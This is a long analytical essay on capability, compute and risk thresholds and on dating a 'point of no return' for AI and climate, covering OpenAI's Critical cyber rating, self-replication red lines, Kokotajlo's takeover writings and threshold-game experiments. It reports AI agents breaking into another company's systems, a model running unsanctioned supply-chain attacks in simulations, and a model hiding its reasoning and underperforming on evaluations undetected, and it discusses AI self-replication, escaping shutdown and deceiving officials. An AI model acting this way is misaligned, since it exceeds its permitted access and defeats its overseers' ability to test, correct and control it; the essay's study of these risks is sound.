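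The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development. It can argue that the rule began to apply only on 1 September, when it confirmed the rating, and that it met the condition for resuming the same day by describing the safeguards. That reading is defensible, but it means the strictest rule in the framework never stopped work on the model. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026. The two-week pause in training that summer was a response to the separate July incident, in which OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

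Still, the threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of a flagship model, require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company with no threshold might have done much less.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards were enough, because the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how much risk is acceptable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight of them would have about an even chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. This isn't the chance of successful misuse, because OpenAI also uses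 filters and account checks.

Evidence about the model's own conduct is mixed as well. OpenAI built a test in which a model could take a short cut by attacking forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a September summary that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise a target through the software it relies on. The two tests differ, so both results can be right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could underperform on evaluations undetected when researchers told it to. This is a problem for the next capability threshold, which will depend on the same kind of test.

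A result AISI published on 1 December supports the Critical rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. In April, the best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a much easier network in 3 of 10 attempts.

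The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding between one model and the next probably reflects all-or-nothing scoring again, rather than a critical point, since a long attack succeeds only if every stage does. The security company Irregular compared the same two generations on many separate challenges. On tests of real systems, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". (Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty of a task for people does not always match its difficulty for a model.) These gains are large, but they show steep improvement rather than a sudden transition. OpenAI set its Critical threshold at some point along that improvement, and capabilities can still rise beyond it.

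### Counting operations

Governments have mostly based their thresholds on training compute rather than on direct judgments of ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may add models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires developers to halt work on a model that crosses its threshold.

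Lawmakers chose compute for practical reasons, and 10²⁵ operations isn't meant to mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, a regulator can check it against chips and electricity, and a model's behavior can't conceal how much was used. A compute threshold also exempts thousands of smaller developers. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute to serve even as a first filter.

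Two well-known models show how the filter can misfire. A common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most of the tests it ran. The European threshold catches the weaker model and misses the stronger one, which took less than a tenth of the compute.

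Such gains in efficiency come steadily. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range from 5 to 14. The time for the requirement to fall tenfold, from California's threshold to Europe's, is then

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

or somewhere between 17 and 47 months across that range. Meanwhile budgets grow, so more and more models exceed a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer remarkable. The line ends up catching too much and too little at once. Nor does it cover the compute that people spend when they use a model, although AISI found that letting models spend more of it in tests changes their measured ability. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and the Californian law provides for a yearly review of the definitions. Either can keep the filter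 roughly in place, provided that someone measures how fast it is drifting.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

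A wait is attractive because nobody has to know where the danger begins. If the important thing is for developers to have time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives, a wait directly gives them some. But 60 to 90 days is only between half and four fifths of the time METR's time horizons now take to double, and other work on the next model could continue during the wait. The law would also need a capability threshold to define "much stronger" and determine when the wait starts, but AI ability has no agreed unit. A company could try to stay below the threshold by releasing improvements in small steps.

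### Red lines and the copying machine

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an enforceable international agreement on limits that would apply to everyone. In early December 2026, no such agreement was in sight. National and European lawmaking has moved fastest, and it mostly regulates how developers manage risk.

Red lines are difficult to set partly for diplomatic reasons and partly because they are hard to word, as the one on self-replication shows. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and declared that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The organisers of the Global Call later included a similar ban among their examples of red lines.

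In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models had already crossed this line. They connected openly available models from Meta and Alibaba to software that let each model run commands on a computer containing the model's own files, and told each to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end, which happened in 5 of 10 trials with Meta's model and 9 of 10 with Alibaba's.

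Few people doubted that the copies ran, but critics objected that they mattered little, since copying files and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator. People fear an AI that survives outside anyone's control. Such an AI would have to get its files out of a guarded data centre, pay for computers to run on and avoid being shut down. AISI tested those stages separately in its RepliBench evaluation of April 2025. It found that some models could do many of the parts, but none posed a credible threat of completing the whole process.

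Read literally, the Beijing sentence still supports Pan and colleagues, because the models were "able to copy" themselves. It also supports their critics, because the researchers had asked the models to do so, which looks a lot like human approval unless the sentence is about what a model could do unasked. The wording leaves that unclear. It also specifies no level of difficulty, so a copy on the same machine counts the same as an escape across the internet.

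In October 2024, two months before the Fudan paper, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that leads only to further tests and preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics. Its definition is now much more demanding: a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm. These changes were reasonable if the original thresholds had been too low. But anyone who had heard that self-replication was a red line, then that models had crossed it, and then that nothing followed, had some reason to take the next red line less seriously.

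### Limits on the probability of harm

Capability and compute thresholds are indirect ways to limit harm. Some researchers argue for setting the limit directly with a **risk threshold**, a tolerated probability of a given harm over a given period. Other industries do this. For example, aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

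A risk threshold has several advantages over a list of abilities. It makes the value judgement visible, because people can ask who agreed to a number such as one chance in a thousand a year. It applies equally to viruses and to hacking. It also takes safeguards into account, whereas under a capability threshold a well-guarded model and an unguarded one count the same until somebody adds a second rule. Finally, it would give a meaning to OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize".

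The trouble starts with the estimate. Imagine a limit of one chance in 1,000 a year that someone uses a certain model to kill more than 1,000 people. An analyst might multiply three numbers:

1. 100 groups a year try to use the model for such an attack.
2. The safeguards let 1% of them through.
3. Of those, 1% succeed.

The result is 0.01 attacks a year, ten times the limit. But all three inputs are guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.0004, less than half the limit, to 0.27, which is 270 times the limit. A company that wants to release the model could easily choose inputs that put the result under the limit.

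Checking such guesses against experience takes a very long time. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000, an observer would need about 3,000 years without an attack. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem because they can measure how often each part fails, and because aircraft fly millions of hours a year. But people who might misuse an AI adapt to whatever stops them. If an AI deceives its evaluators, it is unclear even which possible failures they should measure.

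Anyone who sets a capability threshold still makes unstated guesses about how many people would misuse the capability and how well the safeguards would hold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They recommend basing day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

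The three frameworks only partly meet the need for a numerical risk threshold. Google DeepMind's phrase about "additional expected harm" is a risk threshold without a number. Anthropic now promises a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, but METR reviewed one of these reports and found its argument far from adequate. None of the three companies publishes the probability of catastrophe it would accept. Publishing one would be uncomfortable, and the first figures would be poor, but critics could then dispute a particular input to the estimate, as they can with the limit for haze over South Asia.

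## Dating a point of no return

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, but warnings that it will soon be too late are about the time left to act. To date the point of no return, people who give these warnings have to specify what it will be too late to prevent, which actions they have in mind, and what chance of success they would accept. Pilots have long had a formula for calculating a point of no return in a simple case.

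### Turning back over the ocean

Suppose an aircraft flies out over the ocean and may have to return to the airport it left. The latest time at which it can turn back is

time out = E × H / (O + H)

where E is its endurance (the hours it can fly on its fuel), O is its speed over the ground on the way out and H is its speed over the ground on the way home. The formula holds because the two legs cover the same distance and together take E hours. If the aircraft has fuel for 10 hours, flies out at 500 km/h with the wind behind it and would fly home at 400 km/h, it has to turn back within 10 × 400 / 900 ≈ 4.4 hours. By then it has covered about 2,200 km, and the flight home takes the remaining 5.6 hours.

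A pilot who followed this exactly would land with empty tanks. SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, therefore excludes a minimum fuel reserve from E. With one hour in reserve, the last moment to turn back comes after 4.0 hours. Planners can also allow for an engine failure on the way home. If that cut the speed to 320 km/h without changing the fuel use per hour, the limit would be 3.9 hours without the reserve and 3.5 hours with it. The pilots' website Code7700 uses the term "point of safe return", which is a better name because the date depends on how much safety the planner wants.

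In the 1954 film *The High and the Mighty*, the navigator of an airliner over the Pacific announces that it has just passed the point of no return. In an article, AOPA, an American pilots' association, asks, "But so what?" Passing that point rules out only a return to the departure airport, which is now the slower way to reach land. If the destination in the example is 4,000 km from the start, the aircraft is by then 3.6 hours from landing there and 5.6 hours from home.

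### The climate calculation

In 2017, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues wrote in *On determining the point of no return in climate change* that nobody had a good quantitative measure of when it is too late to start cutting emissions. In 2018, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues published a set of dates in *The point of no return for climate action*. Their calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the outcome and the accepted risk. In the main case, warming in the year 2100 should be at most 2 °C above the average for 1861–1880, with a probability of 67%.
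2. Build a fast model. They fitted a few equations to the results of several dozen simulations with large climate models, and added random noise to reproduce the spread among them.
3. Describe what happens without action. Emissions from fossil fuels grow by 1% a year.
4. Describe the action. From the starting year on, the share of renewable energy rises from 14% by 2 percentage points a year, which takes 43 years to reach 100%.
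5. Delay the start year by year, run the model to 2100 many times for each starting year, and find the first year that gives less than the required probability.

The result is 2035. Other choices of action and risk give different dates for the same target.

| Action | 50% chance of staying below 2 °C | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables rise by 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
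| The same, plus large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air | 2046 | 2042 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Renewables rise by 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All fossil emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The dates span 34 years, although the climate model and the target are the same throughout. Nothing special happens to the simulated climate in any of these years. In the top row, each year of delay lowers the chance of success by a little over one percentage point at first and by more than three points in the late 2030s. The model leaves out the feedbacks that might produce a tipping event, so a point of no return can be a place on a smooth curve where the odds become worse than somebody is willing to accept, even if there is no critical point.

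Aengenheyster and colleagues call raising the share of renewables by 2 percentage points a year "moderate", which could mislead a reader into thinking there is plenty of time. The share rose from 13.55% to 14% between 2005 and 2015, so 2 points a year is more than 40 times as fast.

Small differences in definition also move the dates. Measuring warming from the 18th century instead of 1861–1880 adds 0.13 °C, which brings one of the dates for a 1.5 °C target forward from 2022 to 2016. In 2013 the climate scientist Thomas Stocker calculated that cuts of 5% a year would have to start by 2017 to keep warming to 2 °C, while the table gives 2045 if the share of renewables rises by 5 percentage points a year. The dates differ partly because Stocker's policy cuts 5% of the remaining emissions each year and never quite reaches zero, while the other ends all fossil emissions in about 17 years. Stocker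 also made no allowance for chance. Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as robust to within "a few years", which slightly understates the uncertainty, since a 10% change in the assumed warming effect of greenhouse gases moves the 2051 date by six to eight years.

Some of the dates have already passed. With the moderate action, in which the share of renewables rises by 2 percentage points a year, the date was 2022 for a 95% chance of staying below 2 °C and 2018 for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. If that rise did not start in time, then according to the model it can no longer give those odds. But for a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C, the date is 2035. Even for 1.5 °C at 67%, the date is 2027 if renewables rise by 5 points a year and 2034 if all fossil emissions stop at once. A claim in 2023 that the point of no return for 2 °C had passed would have been true only for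 the moderate action and a 95% chance.

The passing of a date does not test the calculation either, because nobody could have observed anything in 2022 that would confirm or refute it. Critics can check the inputs, though. If emissions have grown by less than 1% a year since 2015, for example, the true dates are later than those in the table. (A public countdown such as "12 years" is only a deadline unless a calculation of this kind stands behind it.)

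### When no allowed policy is enough

Aircraft and climate are both examples of a general problem in viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within limits. Let K be the set of acceptable states and A the set of allowed policies. A state is viable if at least one policy in A keeps the system in K from then on. Once the system leaves the set of viable states, it has passed the point of no return, even if it is still in K and everything looks fine. If chance plays a part, let

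V(t) = the highest probability that any policy in A, starting at time t, keeps the system in K

The point of no return is then the last moment at which V(t) is at least the required probability. Adding a policy to A never makes this moment earlier, and raising the required probability never makes it later.

The two-valley model from climate science shows how a point of no return differs from a critical point. Suppose the system rests in the upper valley at x = 3, and the pressure F suddenly jumps from 0 to 1.1, past the critical point. The upper valley disappears and the system starts to slide. If people can later remove the pressure completely, the valley returns with its ridge at x = 1, so they have 4.2 units of time to act before the system slides past the ridge (with inertia m = 1). If they can reduce F only to 0.9, the ridge returns at x = 1.68 and they have 3.1 units. The system crosses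 the critical point at the same moment in both cases, but the point of no return comes later and depends on how far people can reduce the pressure. With m = 120, they would have about 500 units in the first case and 370 in the second.

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) draws on viability theory to classify such situations. It pictures humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country. In a "shelter" the crew can stop rowing and stay in the sun. "Upstream" is every place from which they can still reach a shelter. Once the boat has gone down the rapids, they can no longer reach one, but they may find a "backwater" where they can stay in the sun as long as they keep rowing. One example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature in every detail but have changed it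 irreversibly.

The river therefore has at least two points of no return. The first is the last chance to reach safety that lasts by itself, and the later one is the last chance to stay safe through constant effort. A warning about AI could refer to either. If people could stay in control only by constantly monitoring every advanced model, they would have only the safety that depends on constant effort.

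Heitzig and colleagues use the term "lakes" for desirable states from which a system can reach a state that stays desirable without further management only by passing through undesirable ones. Anyone who dates a point of no return must therefore decide whether a temporary breach counts as failure. Aengenheyster and colleagues checked the temperature only in 2100, so a world that passed 2 °C in 2070 and cooled back below it by 2100 would count as a success. They note that ruling out such overshoots would make their dates earlier.

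### The ball and the net

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) applied the idea to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote it while he was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He was thinking about career plans. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 15 years might spend six of them on a doctorate, but the chance to prevent the takeover could be gone long before it happens. He argued that the date that matters is when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

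Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. In another, weaker AIs have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

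Later that year, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argued that such a point could come before AI visibly speeds up economic growth. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to transform the economy, but it might be enough to advise a political faction behind the scenes. A misaligned AI might only have to convince officials that its safety training had worked, something many respected people would already believe. If so, Christiano's economic test for gradual takeoff could give its first signal too late.

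Kokotajlo cited European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. This is good evidence that power can shift before growth accelerates. It is much weaker evidence for a point of no return, because he did not identify an action that could have stopped the Europeans in 1500 but not in 1700. He acknowledged that his arguments were not conclusive and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

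The most searching criticism came from a reader's comment on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover*, which objected that he had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it is part of the planner's model of the world. Suppose a 1 kg ball falls from a height of 100 m, which takes about 4.5 seconds. The last moment at which a net can stop the ball depends on how strong the net is. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s has to catch it within 2 seconds. A net twice as strong has 4 seconds, and one that can stop 49 kg·m/s works at any point in the fall. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, using it to decide how strong a net to buy would be circular.

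Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and could have much less later. The critic replied that in practice influence is too complicated to disappear at any identifiable moment, and that a pessimist should think most of it has already gone, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything for the alignment problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss from whatever influence people have at present, so the point lies in the future by definition.

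That reply preserves the concept, but if every generation measures from its own starting position, people can lose nearly all their influence in stages and still be told each time that the point of no return lies ahead. Kokotajlo accepted something close to this when he wrote that, for people in 2010, the point might have been the founding of OpenAI, while for people at the time of writing it could still be years away. A moving reference point is workable for a planner deciding what to do next, but a forecaster needs to fix one starting date.

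Another commenter showed that the set of available actions needs limits too. If it includes everything that is physically possible, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type the source code of a perfectly safe AI. The set should include only actions people know how to carry out. In September 2022 Kokotajlo himself proposed a replacement for the concept, and one reader suggested looking instead for the period in which the probability of catastrophe rises fastest. That period is well defined even if no single day matters, but people can't use it to work out how late they can start.

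### Losing influence gradually

Kokotajlo had acknowledged in 2020 that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed that possibility into a full account of how people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, they need people less, and an organisation that keeps people in charge anyway may lose out to competitors that don't, so each step towards handing over control can make sense to whoever takes it.

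An optimist can reply that people with little power have often gained more. For example, workers without property won the vote in many countries. But employers and armies needed those workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of need to disappear.

A gradual loss can still contain a point of no return. In a toy model, suppose people effectively control 80% of important decisions, and AI takes over another 5 percentage points each year. With full effort, people could win back a tenth of their remaining share each year. At 80% they would regain 8 points a year, more than the 5 they lose, so they would recover. At 50% gains and losses balance, and below 50% even full effort fails. If nobody tries, control falls to 50% after six years. Nobody would notice anything on the day, and a year later people would still control 45% of decisions, with full effort falling short by only half a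 point a year.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that people recover influence in proportion to what they have left. If they could always win back 8 points a year, they could recover from any level. Establishing a point of no return therefore requires more than strong evidence that human influence is shrinking. It also requires evidence that the means of recovery, such as courts, elections and strikes, weaken as influence declines, and fast enough to prevent recovery.

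The entrepreneur Gabriel Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. The soft one comes when people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because AI has become too entangled with the economy, the military or their love lives. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and be about as hard to recover from.

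The first of these claims almost follows from the definitions. The actions people are willing to take are a subset of those they are able to take, and a smaller set of actions can't give a later point of no return. The climate table shows a similar gap. Stopping all fossil emissions at once, which is physically possible, gives a point of no return of 2051, while the moderate action gives 2035.

The claim about recovery is more doubtful, because people can change their minds. One reader asked Alfour how a point of no return could depend on political will, which comes and goes. Alfour answered that he meant a state in which no independent will to govern AI remains, rather than one in which governments happen not to want to. That idea is coherent, but such a state is much harder to observe than a lack of interest. Another reader thought the soft point had clearly passed already. A third brought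 up GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and then restored for paying customers because users missed it. The episode shows that users' attachment can lead a company to reverse a decision to switch off a model, but OpenAI was not forced to do so, and attachment to one product is far from the end of all political will.

### A forecast that expires in January 2027

Kokotajlo also estimated when a point of no return would happen, in a discussion under Karnofsky (2021), *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In November 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if AI had not caused a point of no return by 2036. On 18 January 2022 he put the chance that it would happen within five years, by 18 January 2027, at "something like 20%".

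Between those two comments, he had sketched how he arrived at such numbers. He imagined the year 2030, assumed that trends in hardware, algorithms and spending had continued, and listed six routes by which AI might become able to do something decisive, such as persuading people on a large scale or speeding up AI research. He gave the routes probabilities of 65%, 20%, 60%, 25%, 33% and 20%, and guessed that the chance of at least one was about 80%. If the routes were independent, that chance would be over 95%, so he must have assumed that they overlap.

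Karnofsky found the numbers too high. He pointed out that people in 1970 or 1990 could also have listed several routes to a point of no return, and would have been wrong to expect one within 15 years. He also doubted that persuasion could be decisive unless AI could get more than half the population to do whatever its users wanted. Kokotajlo had a less exotic scenario in mind, in which propaganda and censorship would steadily improve and make governments worse at dealing with any new problem.

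Kokotajlo and Karnofsky disagree about persuasion, which makes the forecast hard to resolve. If public debate gets worse by 2027, Kokotajlo might count that towards a point of no return, while Karnofsky would see it as ordinary politics. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay about AI forecasts, expects people to disagree for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", as they have about whether artificial general intelligence already exists.

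Kokotajlo did say how he would respond to the outcome. If the point did not seem to have been reached after five years, that would be a "20%-sized blow" to his timelines. This is right only if people would notice the crossing. Suppose they would notice it with probability d. If nobody notices anything, the chance that it has happened anyway is

0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − d))

If a crossing would certainly be detected (d = 1), the probability falls from 20% to zero. With d = 0.5 it falls to 11%, and with d = 0.1 only to 18%. In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios the crossing would be hard to detect, since an AI that has quietly convinced officials that it is safe leaves no obvious trace. The harder the crossing is to detect, the less an uneventful January counts against his forecast.

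Even a clear "no" would be weak evidence about his judgement, because he thought "no" was 80% likely. A sceptic who gave "yes" a 1% chance would have considered "no" only about 1.2 times as likely as he did.

Some narrower questions can be answered. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could still shut down the service on which it trained its agents, so people had not passed Alfour's hard point with those agents. But a successful shutdown at one company does not settle whether concerned people can still significantly reduce the risk from AI, because that depends on what would happen if they tried.

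In 2022, Kokotajlo could have made the forecast resolvable by naming a panel with a range of views and a list of actions, such as an international halt to large training runs. Each year, the panel would estimate how likely those actions were to prevent a takeover if governments began them at once. The point of no return would count as passed if the median estimate fell below, say, a quarter of its 2022 value. This would measure informed opinion rather than influence itself, and the panel could be wrong, but he and Karnofsky would know in January who had won.

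### Stating a point of no return

The information that the aircraft and climate calculations require fits into one sentence:

> If [who] have not begun [action] by [date], the chance of avoiding [outcome] falls below [probability], assuming [what happens until then and how fast the action works].

For the main climate case it reads:

If countries have not begun by 2035 to raise the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year, the chance of keeping warming in 2100 to at most 2 °C falls below 67%. This assumes that emissions grow by 1% a year until 2035 and that nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air.

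To date the point of no return for AI, someone has to estimate how long the danger will take to arrive and subtract the time the action needs. Suppose governments need 18 months to negotiate a halt to large training runs and set up inspections, and AI time horizons must double six more times before a model could resist being switched off. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 21.6 months, so governments have 3.6 months to begin. If three doublings are enough, they are already about seven months late. If six are needed but each takes seven months, they have two years to begin.

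Nobody knows how many doublings it would take, or whether time horizons are the right thing to measure. An honest estimate would therefore give several dates with the assumption behind each, as Aengenheyster and colleagues did. It would also need a distribution for each input, rather than a single guess, to turn the subtraction into a probability. Someone without those distributions can still argue that governments should start soon, since delay uses up time they may need, but should not present a particular date as the last chance.

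A second sentence should name the best action left if the date passes. For the aircraft over the ocean, that is to fly on to the destination. In the climate case, it may be to cut emissions faster or to accept worse odds of staying below 2 °C. For AI, it might be a shorter halt that fewer countries have to join, with a lower chance of success.

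## How people respond to thresholds and deadlines

Governments can't easily rally around a range of possible points of no return, so campaigners usually pick one number. This is defensible, because a threshold can usefully influence the people who have to act even if nothing in the process changes at that point. Experiments have tested both this argument and the fear that such thresholds backfire.

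### Why a line can be worth drawing

The smallest nuclear warhead the US Army deployed had the force of 10 to 20 tonnes of TNT, roughly as much as the largest conventional bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that each side can still expect the other to recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a rule, whereas a limit of 15 tonnes would lead to disputes over whether 16 was acceptable. He called such a conspicuous solution a focal point. People who can't bind each other settle on it because each expects the others to.

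A sharp line is also easier to monitor and enforce. An inspector can establish whether a factory uses a banned chemical, but if the rule is to use "as little as is reasonable", the factory's lawyers can dispute what that means. On a sliding scale, everyone can truthfully say that their own small exception hardly matters. A sharp line prevents this, but it treats nearly identical cases differently and gives nobody a reason to do better than the rule requires.

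People cooperate much more readily when they believe that a critical point exists and know where it is. This is a good defence of safety limits, triggers and deadlines, but it is not evidence that there is a critical point.

### A game with a hidden line

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

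Ten of the groups knew they needed to buy 150 chips. The obvious solution was for each student to buy 15, which left everyone with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Eight groups succeeded. The other two each failed because one member bought far fewer chips than promised.

For other groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold after the game, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. These students proposed 166 chips on average and pledged about 158 per group, but bought only 77. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. By contrast, all ten groups succeeded when students knew the threshold and only the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

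The explanation lies in what a single chip is worth. Suppose a group has bought just enough chips to be safe, and one student considers withholding a €1 chip. That saves €0.95, because the student also gives up a €0.05 payment. If the group knows the line exactly, withholding the chip costs the student €15. If the line could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, withholding one adds only one percentage point to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €0.15. Withholding then pays, and it pays for everyone. In general, it pays when

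range > loss / (price of a chip − own return) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges on both sides of this value, again with ten groups of ten for each.

| Chips needed | Expected cost of withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
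|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Success therefore collapsed about where the theory predicted, although it is another all-or-nothing score, and the share of students who kept their pledges fell more gradually. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the 2014 paper appears to reuse those groups.)

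Countries negotiate repeatedly and see what the others do, so Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each. Groups that knew they had to contribute $120 avoided the loss 90% of the time. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%, much better than in the single-round game. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to $84–156 made no difference (38%), while narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, though with ten groups per version that increase could be luck. In the narrowest version, about $2 more from each player would have made the group completely safe, but only two groups in ten contributed enough.

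An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. They also cite an experiment in which a target at the halfway point modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target.

All of these players risked small sums and knew the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds for an ice sheet or an AI system. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

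### Announcing more precision than anyone has

These results create a temptation to state a threshold more precisely than the evidence allows. Suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, and an official announces that it is 150. If everyone believes the official, the group buys 150 chips and has an even chance of avoiding the loss. A group that is told the true range buys about 77 chips and has no chance, so the false announcement would work better, at least once.

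But the announcement works only if people believe it, and governments employ scientists who can look up the range. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no such scientific view of the threshold existed. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a political one would not be a credible threat. The countries then pledged cuts that virtually guaranteed missing the target, as the game predicts for players who doubt that the threshold is exactly where it was announced. A group that does believe the threshold is 150 has no reason to buy 200, so it stops halfway through the range where the threshold could actually lie.

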